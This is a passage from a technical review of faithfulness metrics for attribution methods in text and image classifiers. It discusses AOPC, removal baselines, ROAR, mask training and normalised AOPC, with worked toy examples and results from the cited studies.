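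### Changing the replacement can change the winner

If strangeness lowered every method's curve equally, comparisons between methods would still be fair. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, show that they may not be. They tested three attribution methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2, changing 20% of the words in each sentence:

| Attribution | AOPC with deletion | AOPC with sampled words |
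|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 |

Leave-one-out computes its scores by deleting words, and it ranks first when the test also deletes them. Marg, which averages over the words that BERT suggests for a gap, ranks first when the test replaces words with samples from BERT. HEDGE, which computes its scores with padding, ranks last in both columns, but it ranked first in a third test that Ju and colleagues designed around padding. That test padded the *unimportant* words, so it changed which words were removed as well as what replaced them, which makes it weaker evidence about the effect of replacement alone.

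Ju and colleagues conclude that a removal test only measures how similar two attribution methods are. That conclusion is too strong, because a deletion curve removes many tokens together, whereas leave-one-out removes one at a time. Similarity also doesn't explain every reversal in how methods rank. In their later paper on hierarchical explanations, Ju and colleagues padded or deleted the top 10% of words in SST-2 sentences. Leave-one-out beat L-Shapley, an approximation of Shapley values, by 34.8 to 31.9 with padding, but lost by 34.6 to 38.8 with deletion.

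In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same instability in image models. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 photographs. The methods' ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the baseline, as image researchers usually call the replacement. Results were similar for a vision transformer.

They also show that the problem doesn't need a complicated model. Suppose the output is a weighted sum:

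$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

In a linear model, setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_i x_i$, which is its Input×Gradient score. Picard and colleagues prove that Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion (removing one part at a time) are optimal for deletion with a zero baseline. If the test instead adds random noise $\xi$ to the feature, the output changes by $w_i\xi$, which doesn't depend on $x_i$. The optimal methods are then saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

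For example, take two features with values 10 and 1 and weights 0.1 and 0.5. Setting them to zero changes the output by 1.0 and 0.5, so the first feature matters more. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by 0.05 and 0.25 on average, so the second matters more. Both rankings are correct, because the two tests measure the effects of different changes to the input.

This argument carries over to text. If a model were linear in its token embeddings, with gradient $g_i$ at token $i$, then replacing the embedding $e_i$ with a zero vector or with the mask embedding $m$ would lower the output by

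$$e_i \cdot g_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad (e_i - m)\cdot g_i$$

The first is Input×Gradient, and the second is Integrated Gradients with the mask as its baseline. Real language models aren't linear, but a method may still gain an advantage if it uses the same replacement as the test. Edin and colleagues use the mask token to compute AOPC and also to compute Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out. Input×Gradient and attention don't use a mask, so they can't gain this advantage.

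The image rankings don't carry over to text, because blur and average colour have no close equivalent for words, and a token can be deleted outright, whereas removed pixels must be replaced with some colour. Picard and colleagues also found that insertion rankings changed much less with the baseline than deletion rankings. This is a poor reason to prefer insertion, because most of the insertion score came from steps where the image was still far from the training data. They suggest that insertion favours methods that make the image resemble the training data again as quickly as possible. Whether insertion is as stable for text is a separate question.

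Their more general finding probably does apply to text. None of the existing baselines they tried both removed information well and kept the image familiar. Text has a similar trade-off. A mask removes a word's content but may be unfamiliar, while a fluent substitute is familiar but adds content of its own.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to make the damage familiar. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

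1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in all of them with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged images, and measure their accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and compare the results with random removal.

If accuracy falls further than it does with random removal, the removed pixels held information that the remaining pixels lack. The basic gradient methods in the study did no better than random ranking. The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets and trained five networks for each setting.

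A bigger problem is that the retrained networks are not the network that produced the attributions. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed inputs mattered to the original. Their own artificial example shows why the difference matters. They generated 16 features for each data point:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

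The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. Only four of the 16 features contain $z$, because the other twelve entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are zero. The shared noise $\eta$ enters all 16. Hooker and colleagues say the worst possible ranking puts the twelve features without $z$ first. When they removed features in that order from a linear model, accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it held up until all twelve were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

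But the original model probably depended on those twelve features. The noise is much larger than the signal, so a good linear model has to cancel it, and the twelve features help because they show how large $\eta$ is. A least-squares fit will generally give them nonzero weights. Removing them damages the original model, but a retrained model can cancel the noise using the remaining features. ROAR measures which features contain information about the label that the others don't, while faithfulness is about which features the existing model uses. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common framework for faithfulness tests because it changes the model as well as the input.

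Redundant evidence is another difficulty. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a faithful attribution might give all the credit to "great". A model retrained without that word can use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high even though the attribution was faithful. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the attributions after each round of retraining. The retrained model's attribution should pick out "liked", and the next round masks it. Recursive ROAR masks tokens because deleting them would change the length of the text, which can itself be a clue to the label.

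One study tested two types of model on eight datasets and scored each attribution method by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. A score of 100% means that accuracy fell immediately to its level for fully masked text. No method consistently scored best. With RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7% on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, but −27.9%, worse than random masking, on one set of artificial reasoning puzzles.

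The masks can also reveal the correct label. If masking based on the attribution for that label removes "bad" from negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, such as "not bad at all", the retrained model can learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but not more. In work on images, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) similarly notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained model extra cues. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

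Retraining is feasible for a small classifier, but a large language model would have to be retrained for every attribution method, removal level and random seed. Even then, the result would describe a method's average performance over a dataset, so it would be of little help to a developer who wants to check one explanation of one answer.

### Training on damaged text in advance

Training one model to handle missing tokens from the start takes less computation. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training example with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This *counterfactual training* lowered accuracy on intact text by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on text with missing tokens, where the differences between replacements almost disappeared.

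Counterfactual training also changed the faithfulness scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 points for ordinary BERT models to 36.3 for counterfactually trained ones. On SNLI, the training reversed the sufficiency ranking of LIME and Anchors, which looks for a small set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction. Anchors scored better than LIME with ordinary training (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better) but worse with counterfactual training (31.0 against 27.1). Hase and colleagues take such changes as evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort the metrics. But the training may also have changed which words the models rely on, and the scores cannot separate these two causes.

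Madsen and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to the whole curve by leaving half of each training batch intact and masking the other half at random rates between 0% and 100%. On average over 16 datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on intact text, but training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed on the reasoning puzzles.

They checked the result in two ways. First, they tested classifiers on inputs containing only masks, where a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. The mask-trained models did, but ordinary fine-tuned models did worse. Second, they statistically compared the model's internal activations on test texts masked in the order of each attribution with those on randomly masked texts. With a few exceptions at 100% masking, they found no sign that the inputs were unfamiliar.

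Leave-one-out did very well on these models. On SST-2, the area between its curve and the random curve was 51.6 points, compared with 31.8 for Integrated Gradients and 12.2 for plain gradients. Madsen and colleagues expected this, because masking a token no longer produces a strange input. But leave-one-out replaces tokens the same way the test does, so some of its lead may come from the favouritism that Ju and colleagues describe.

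The two remedies don't always give the same result. On the second set of reasoning puzzles, gradients scored 57.8% and Integrated Gradients 42.0% with Recursive ROAR. With mask training they were about level, at 96.3% and 98.3%. Both experiments used RoBERTa-base, but the trained models were different, so neither result can show which method is more faithful for an ordinary RoBERTa.

With mask training, a developer can deploy the same model that the test examines, which is impossible with ROAR. But the developer must decide on it before training, so the method cannot show whether an attribution is faithful for a model already in use that was trained without masks. It also relies on RoBERTa's prior exposure to masks, which decoders lack. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding mask tokens to a decoder's training text, or stating in a chat model's prompt that "[REDACTED]" marks missing words,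 but leave both for future work.

### Fluent replacements for decoders

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, leave the decoder unchanged and train a second model, the editor, to fill in masked words so that the sentence fits a given label. To test an attribution, they mask the top-ranked 10% of tokens and have the editor fill them in to fit the classifier's second most likely label. If the prediction doesn't change, they try 20%, and so on up to 50%. An attribution scores well if the editor can change the prediction by replacing few tokens.

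They compared three editors with ordinary replacements on two versions of the decoder Gemma-2b. One they had fine-tuned on SST-2, and the other was the standard instruction-tuned model. They counted an altered sentence as out of distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution methods:

| Replacement | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
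|---|---|---|
| Words from an editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| True deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |

Hase and colleagues preferred blocked attention and masks for BERT-type models, but here these methods nearly always did worse than deletion on the instruction-tuned decoder. However, deleting the tokens that KernelSHAP ranked highest produced an unfamiliar sentence 81.4% of the time, compared with 19.9% for a gradient method. The effect of unfamiliar input can therefore differ greatly between two attributions in the same test, so it may not cancel out when they are compared.

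The low numbers for the fine-tuned model are not very reassuring, because fine-tuning tends to make models worse at noticing unusual text, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge. A sentence full of masks may pass the check and still be strange. However, the ranking of attribution methods on this model was similar whichever replacement was used. On the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three editors were close to one another.

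The editor test measures something slightly different from deletion, because changing "great" to "awful" removes evidence for one label and adds evidence for another. An attribution therefore scores well if it finds places where a rewrite can change the prediction, which may not be the words that supported the original prediction. The editor could also change the prediction through a quirk of the classifier. The method needs a trained editor, takes a lot of compute for long texts, and has so far been tested only on classification. A long generated answer has no obvious second-choice label to edit toward.

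### Does it matter if the text looks like nonsense?

A deletion test isn't invalid just because the damaged text makes no sense to people, since the test is about the model. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages, and then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time, which shows that it often didn't need the question.

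Hase and colleagues accept part of this reply. They argue that, for a single trained model, the confidence undoubtedly dropped because the tokens changed and this model responds to the change in this way. Asking what it would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model. This is a good answer to Hooker and colleagues' claim that nobody can interpret the drop without retraining.

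Their remaining objection is about what people take an explanation to mean. Suppose we fine-tune BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, and then explain each prediction by masking the word. Each explanation then compares the word with a lone mask, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. If the model gives "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive and the mask 0.20, "good" gets a score of 0.75. With another random seed, the mask might get 0.90, which would reduce the score to 0.05, even if both models treat every real word identically. Most readers would think the score showed what the model had learned about "good", when much of it came from the random seed.

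A removal test thus needs inputs similar to the text the model was trained on, whether or not they make sense to people. Masked text can qualify if the model was trained on similar examples, and a fluent sentence can be unusual for a model trained on little text like it. The purpose of the test also matters. A developer whose users will send messages with missing words needs to know how the gaps affect the model's output. But a ranking that holds for only one way of replacing words is weak evidence of which words the model relies on in ordinary messages.

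## Can AOPC be compared between models or between inputs?

AOPC scores from two studies may not be comparable even if both studies remove tokens in exactly the same way. An AOPC of 0.60 can be the highest score any ranking can get for one model and below the lowest possible score for another. In a paper at the ACL conference in July 2025, Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with four toy models and then look for the same problem in real classifiers.

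### Two sums with different best scores

The first toy model is the four-token sum that introduced the notation, and the second is the same kind of sum with different weights:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

$f_1$ and $f_2$ both fall from 1 to 0 as we remove the tokens, and the true attribution is again the list of weights. Removing the tokens of $f_1$ in order of decreasing weight gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and an AOPC of 0.75. For $f_2$, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the AOPC is 0.90.

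Both attributions are perfect, and $f_2$ scores higher only because most of its output depends on a single token. Relying on few tokens may be good in a model, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately from faithfulness, using entropy (how evenly importance is spread across tokens).

The reverse rankings give the lowest possible scores. For $f_1$, the drops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.50. For $f_2$, they are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.35. Every attribution of $f_1$ therefore scores between 0.50 and 0.75, and every attribution of $f_2$ between 0.35 and 0.90.

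### Redundancy moves the whole range

The other two models combine their inputs in pairs:

$$f_3(x) = 0.7(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ OR } x_4)$$

$$f_4(x) = 0.7(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ AND } x_4)$$

In the OR model, the first removal has no effect, because the other token in the pair is still there. The best order removes both tokens of the heavier pair first. Removing $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ in turn gives drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, and an AOPC of 0.60. The worst order removes one token from each pair, then the remaining token of the lighter pair. Its drops are 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0, and its AOPC is 0.325.

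In the AND model, removing one token from a pair eliminates that pair's whole contribution. The order $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$ gives drops of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.925. The worst order removes the lighter pair first, giving drops of 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.65. The worst ranking for the AND model therefore has a higher AOPC than the best ranking for the OR model.

### Rescaling by the attainable limits

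Edin and colleagues' remedy, Normalized AOPC, measures where a score falls between the lowest and highest scores possible for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

This formula is from the pseudocode in their Algorithm 1. The paper's printed equation 8 subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead, which would give scores from −1 to 0 and is evidently a misprint. With the correct formula, the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. The same formula applies to sufficiency, which Edin and colleagues define as the AOPC in least-relevant-first order, but there 0 is the best score.

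A raw AOPC of 0.65 is possible for both sums. For $f_1$, the removal order $x_1, x_2, x_4, x_3$ produces it, and for $f_2$ the order $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ does. After normalisation the two scores differ:

$$\frac{0.65-0.50}{0.75-0.50} = 0.60 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.65-0.35}{0.90-0.35} \approx 0.55$$

Normalisation fixes the worst and best scores at 0 and 1, but it doesn't fix where chance falls between them. We can work this out for the toy models by averaging AOPC over all 24 removal orders:

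| Model | Lower limit | Random order | Upper limit | Random order, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (sum) | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$ (sum) | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $f_3$ (OR) | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| $f_4$ (AND) | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.67 |

A normalised score of 0.60 is well above chance for the OR model and below chance for the AND model.

A correct attribution doesn't always reach 1 either. The Shapley values are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15 for both the OR and the AND model. Ranking the tokens by these values gives the OR model its best possible AOPC of 0.60, and so a normalised score of 1. The same ranking gives the AND model an AOPC of 0.85, or 0.73 after normalisation, because the best order for that model removes one token from each pair first. Normalised AOPC is fairer than the raw score, but a gap between two models can still come from how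 they combine tokens. Reporting the normalised score of random rankings next to each method's score would help.

### Searching for the limits

We can find the limits by hand for the toy models, but for a real classifier we have to search for the removal orders with the highest and lowest AOPC. Edin and colleagues' exact version computes AOPC for every order. An input of $N$ tokens has $N!$ orders, which is 120 for five tokens and about 479 million for twelve, the longest inputs they use it on.

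They count one forward pass per order, but fewer are enough. The target score after some removals depends only on which tokens are gone, so many orders share the same altered texts. Twelve tokens have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, and once we have stored the score of each one, we can find the best order by adding up drops. This doesn't help much with longer texts, because 37 tokens have about 137 billion subsets.

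The approximate version uses beam search, which Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, had used to build explanations that score as well as possible. The search for the upper limit works as follows:

1. Remove each token alone, and keep the $B$ tokens with the largest drops.
2. Extend each kept order by every token not yet in it, and add the new drop to that order's running total.
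3. Keep the $B$ orders with the highest totals, and repeat until every token is gone.

A second search finds the lower limit by keeping the orders with the lowest totals. Both searches can compare unfinished orders because AOPC is a sum over steps, so each unfinished order already has a partial score. Together, the two searches need about $BN^2$ forward passes, compared with $N$ for an ordinary AOPC score.

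The search can miss the true limit if tokens matter only in combination. With $B=1$ on the OR model, none of the four possible first removals causes a drop, so the choice among them is arbitrary. If the search happens to remove $x_3$ first, it will next remove $x_4$, the only removal that causes an immediate drop, and end with an AOPC of 0.40 instead of 0.60. A perfect ranking would then get a normalised score of 3.67. A beam that is too small can only make the range too narrow, so normalised scores above 1 or below 0 are a sign that $B$ should be larger.

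To choose $B$, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and keep doubling it until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. A small beam is often enough. On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, Zhou and Shah increased the beam from 1 to 100, and the average AOPC of the orders they found rose only from 0.717 to 0.740, while the time per sentence rose from 0.38 to 4.37 seconds. They were searching for a large gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so 0.740 isn't quite an upper limit. Edin and colleagues settled on a beam of 5 for four of their five datasets. The fifth, the news dataset AG-News, needed 1,000, although its texts are shorter than the Yelp and IMDB reviews. They suspect that the AG-News classifiers use combinations of words that must be removed together, as in the OR model, but they haven't tested this.

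### Twelve real classifiers

Edin and colleagues scored eight attribution methods on twelve publicly available classifiers: attention, DecompX, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out. The classifiers have 66 to 124 million parameters and are based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Their tasks are sentiment (Yelp, IMDB and SST-2), news topics (AG-News) and sentence pairs (SNLI).

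They first ran the exact search on 339 Yelp reviews with a median length of five words. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. The limits also varied a lot between reviews within each model, so comparing raw scores between inputs has the same problem. The two models differ in both architecture and training data, so we can't tell which contributes more to the gap.

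On the longer texts, Edin and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the rankings before and after normalisation. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so a value of 0.90 means one pair in twenty swapped, and 0.25 means three in eight did.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
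|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the order of the models more than the order of the methods. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the models kept their order exactly. The AG-News and SNLI figures are the least certain, because each dataset has only three models, which form only three pairs.

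As with endpoint normalisation, the order of methods is stable because every attribution has the same limits on a single input. Rescaling can therefore reverse a ranking only when we average over inputs, and the correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 suggest that this happens occasionally. Shanklin and colleagues use the stability of the order on a single input to decide when two faithfulness criteria are equivalent. Edin and colleagues advise normalising every comparison between models, even between two copies trained with different random seeds. They think normalisation is unnecessary for ranking methods within one model, but say they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

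Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same data. All the other methods also did much worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that this model violates the simplifying assumptions behind most attribution methods, such as the independence of features. It is also possible that methods lose points on the RoBERTa model even when they compute their scores exactly, as can happen with the AND model.

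Normalisation doesn't remove the effects of strange inputs either. For GPT-2 on SNLI, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were about the same, so removing the supposedly unimportant tokens first lowered the predicted probability about as much as removing the important ones first. Edin and colleagues attribute this to the end-of-sequence tokens they used as replacements. The limits used for normalisation are computed from the same kind of altered text, so a better search for those limits cannot correct the problem.

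### Which earlier findings are in doubt?

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC scores across models. Several of them introduce a training method or an architecture and present a better AOPC as evidence that it makes a model's explanations more faithful. The score may instead be better because the new model has a higher maximum possible AOPC, for example because it relies on fewer words.

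This casts doubt on the eleven studies but doesn't refute them, because Edin and colleagues didn't rerun any of them. The correlations suggest that some claims are more likely to hold than others. On the three sentiment datasets, 93% to 97% of the model pairs kept their order for comprehensiveness, but more than a quarter swapped for sufficiency on Yelp and SST-2.

We can partly check one of the eleven, the study by Hase and colleagues of models trained on text with missing tokens. On BoolQ, the best comprehensiveness score they found by searching directly for sets of tokens fell from 72.8 on the ordinary models to 47.8 on the specially trained ones. LIME's score also fell, which alone would look like a loss of faithfulness, but as a share of the best known score it rose from 71% to 76%, so LIME did slightly better relative to what was attainable. This calculation is rough because it leaves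 out the lower limit. Hase and colleagues also warned against preferring the ordinary models as "more easily explained".

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, compared inputs instead of architectures. They fine-tuned BERT on one dataset and measured faithfulness on that dataset and two others, expecting lower scores on the unfamiliar texts. The scores often rose. For a model trained on Yelp, the results with DeepLIFT were:

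| Test data | DeepLIFT, comprehensiveness | Random scores, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The advantage over random scores is 0.04 in every case. The raw scores increased because removing words, whichever they were, changed the model's output more on unfamiliar reviews. Edin and colleagues' criticism applies more to the raw numbers than to the conclusions of Chrysostomou and Aletras, who called the increases misleading and recommended reporting a random baseline.

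### Irrelevant words in long texts

Normalisation changed the results more on short texts than on long ones. Edin and colleagues suspect this is because a model uses only a few words of a long text, so most removal steps change nothing and these steps dominate the average.

For example, suppose we add 96 tokens that have no effect on either model's output. For $f_1$, a perfect ranking removes the four useful tokens first, and the drop stays at 1.0 for the other 96 steps, so AOPC is 0.99. The worst ranking removes them last and scores 0.02. For $f_2$, the best and worst scores become 0.996 and 0.014. The gap between the two models' best scores shrinks from 0.15 with four tokens to 0.006 with 100.

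The models have become easier to compare, but a mistake in the ranking now costs much less. Suppose an attribution of $f_1$ puts five useless tokens ahead of the four useful ones:

| Length of text | Best AOPC | AOPC with the mistake | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tokens | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 100 tokens | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The top five tokens are useless in both cases, but the normalised score is terrible for the short text and excellent for the long one, because it compares the mistake with all the worse mistakes that were possible. Averages over texts of very different lengths are therefore hard to interpret, with or without normalisation. For long texts, the first few steps of the curve are more informative than the whole area.

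### Long prompts

For BERT and an input of 100 tokens, the beam search took Edin and colleagues about one minute on an A100 GPU. With 512 tokens, the longest input BERT accepts, it took about ten minutes. A thousand such texts would take about a week. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so researchers can store and reuse them for every method they test on that model.

For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, a beam size of 5 requires $5 \times 2{,}000^2$, or about 20 million, forward passes, compared with 21 for the 20-step deletion test in *DeltaTrace*. At ten passes a second, 20 million passes would take 23 days. If the prompt needed a beam size of 1,000, as AG-News did, it would require four billion passes.

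Searching over sentences is more realistic. With a beam of 5, a prompt of 100 sentences would need about 50,000 passes, and one of 15 sentences only about 1,100. Testing every subset of the 15 sentences would give an exact answer and take 32,768 passes. The attribution methods would then have to rank sentences too. Grouping tokens into 5% blocks by their scores, as *DeltaTrace* does, wouldn't help, because the blocks, and therefore the limits, would differ between methods.

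Most researchers use endpoint normalisation instead. Carton and colleagues introduced a version for comprehensiveness and sufficiency because some models strongly favour one label even for an empty text. Their personal-attack classifier predicted "no attack" by default, so an empty set of highlights looked perfectly sufficient for that label. Dividing by the difference between the model's predictions for the full and the empty text corrects this. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) still uses this correction, with a fully masked text as the baseline.

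Endpoint normalisation has no effect on the four toy models, because their curves already run from 1 to 0. Their best scores still range from 0.60 to 0.925, because normalisation fixes only the ends of the curve and the attainable area depends on how far the curve can fall between them. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses the area between the two perturbation curves and rescales the results for each sample. It warns that the realistic maximum still depends on the model and is always below 1. A perfect attribution gives an area between the curves of 0.25 for $f_1$ and 0.55 for $f_2$.

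A curve can also fall below its endpoint, where every word is masked. In Madsen and colleagues' relative scores, a curve that falls to the endpoint immediately gets 100%. When they searched for the most damaging removal order for their mask-trained models on SST-2, the score reached 187%. Masking only the words that support the correct label can push the model towards the opposite label, which lowers accuracy more than masking everything does.

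Endpoint normalisation should work best when only a few tokens of a long prompt matter and none of them oppose the response. The rescaled limits are then close to 0 and 1 for any model, as in the example with 96 useless tokens. The condition that only a few tokens matter is less likely to hold for a long response, where many prompt tokens each make some of the wording slightly more likely.

Comparing with random rankings takes far less computation than searching for limits. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports a win rate, which is how often the top-ranked tokens preserve the prediction better than random sets of the same size. Using 50 random sets takes about 50 extra passes per input, and a win rate of 50% is chance level for every model. When Basu and Chakraborty applied the same idea to steps of written reasoning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw comprehensiveness of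 0.86 on sentiment but a win rate of only 20%, because removing almost any steps would have done as much damage. The win rate doesn't show how close an attribution comes to the best possible one, and it still depends on how the removed tokens are replaced. For attention scores from a Llama 3.2 model on sentence pairs, it was 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens and 42.6% when they filled the gaps with words from other examples.

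## Can a metric test the sizes of the scores as well as their order?

AOPC and the deletion area depend only on the order of the scores. Take the four-token sum $f_1$, whose weights from largest to smallest are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and three attributions that all rank its tokens correctly:

| Attribution | Scores, from the top-ranked token down |
|---|---|
| Exaggerated | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 |
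| Exact | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Flattened | 0.30, 0.27, 0.23, 0.20 |

All three produce the deletion curve 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and a deletion area of 0.375, although the first gives the top token 90% of the credit and the last gives it 30%.

Whether this is a defect depends on how people use the scores. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a list of scores could be a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking, or just a way to pick out a few important features. A lender who has to give the main reasons for refusing credit mainly needs to pick out the important features. But someone who reports that one sentence accounts for 90% of an answer is making a claim about size, which a test of order cannot check.

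### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

In 2024, Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, proposed Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) for images. It compares how fast the output falls with how fast the attribution runs out. For deletion, it works as follows:

1. Remove the features from the largest absolute score down, and rescale the target score to run from 1 to 0. This gives the response curve, $m_k$.
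2. After each removal, work out what share of the total absolute score belongs to the features that are still there. If $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$, this second curve is

$$d_k = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} |a_{r_j}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |a_i|}$$

3. Take the gap between the curves, $|m_k - d_k|$, as a penalty.
4. Add the penalty to the response curve, clip the result to between 0 and 1, and compute the area. Lower is better.

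The insertion version uses rising curves and subtracts the penalty, so higher is better. For the exaggerated attribution of $f_1$, the deletion version gives:

| Tokens removed | Response | Remaining attribution | Penalty | Sum, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

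The area under the last column is 0.56. The area is 0.46 for the flattened attribution and stays at 0.375 for the exact one, which has no penalty. Multiplying all the scores by ten would change nothing, because only the shares matter. Adding 0.2 to every exact score would flatten the shares and worsen the result, but it would not change the ordinary deletion area.

Walker and colleagues were mainly concerned with noise, meaning small nonzero scores spread over unimportant pixels. For a photograph of a warplane, a noisy variant of Integrated Gradients had an insertion area of 0.992. Guided backpropagation, another gradient method, produced a much cleaner map but had a slightly smaller area, 0.975. Subtracting their penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 gave MAS scores of 0.809 and 0.908, so MAS ranked the cleaner map higher.

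They then tested the metric itself by altering the scores. Adding a constant to every score left the ordinary areas unchanged but moved the MAS results by 20 to 28 (apparently percent). Adding random noise changed both kinds of metric, but MAS changed more. They summarise this as a fourfold gain in sensitivity. The result for constants follows from the definition, since a metric that uses the sizes of the scores will normally change when those sizes do.

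The consistency test is more informative. For 5,000 images, each metric ranked the same three attribution methods, and Krippendorff's alpha measured how well the rankings agreed from image to image. On ImageNet, the values were:

| Metric | ResNet-101 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion area | 0.479 | 0.128 |
| MAS insertion | 0.634 | 0.491 |
| Deletion area | 0.378 | 0.330 |
| MAS deletion | 0.678 | 0.669 |

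In all 24 comparisons, MAS rankings also changed less when Walker and colleagues replaced the usual blurred or black baseline with random values or the average colour.

However, a metric can rank methods consistently and still be wrong. The curve of remaining attribution doesn't depend on the model's output or on the baseline, so it could make the rankings steadier without making them more faithful. Walker and colleagues chose methods whose maps look very different, and for the ResNet, MAS regularly ranked the noisy gradient map last and the clean one first. A measure of sharpness that never ran the model would probably rank such maps very consistently too.

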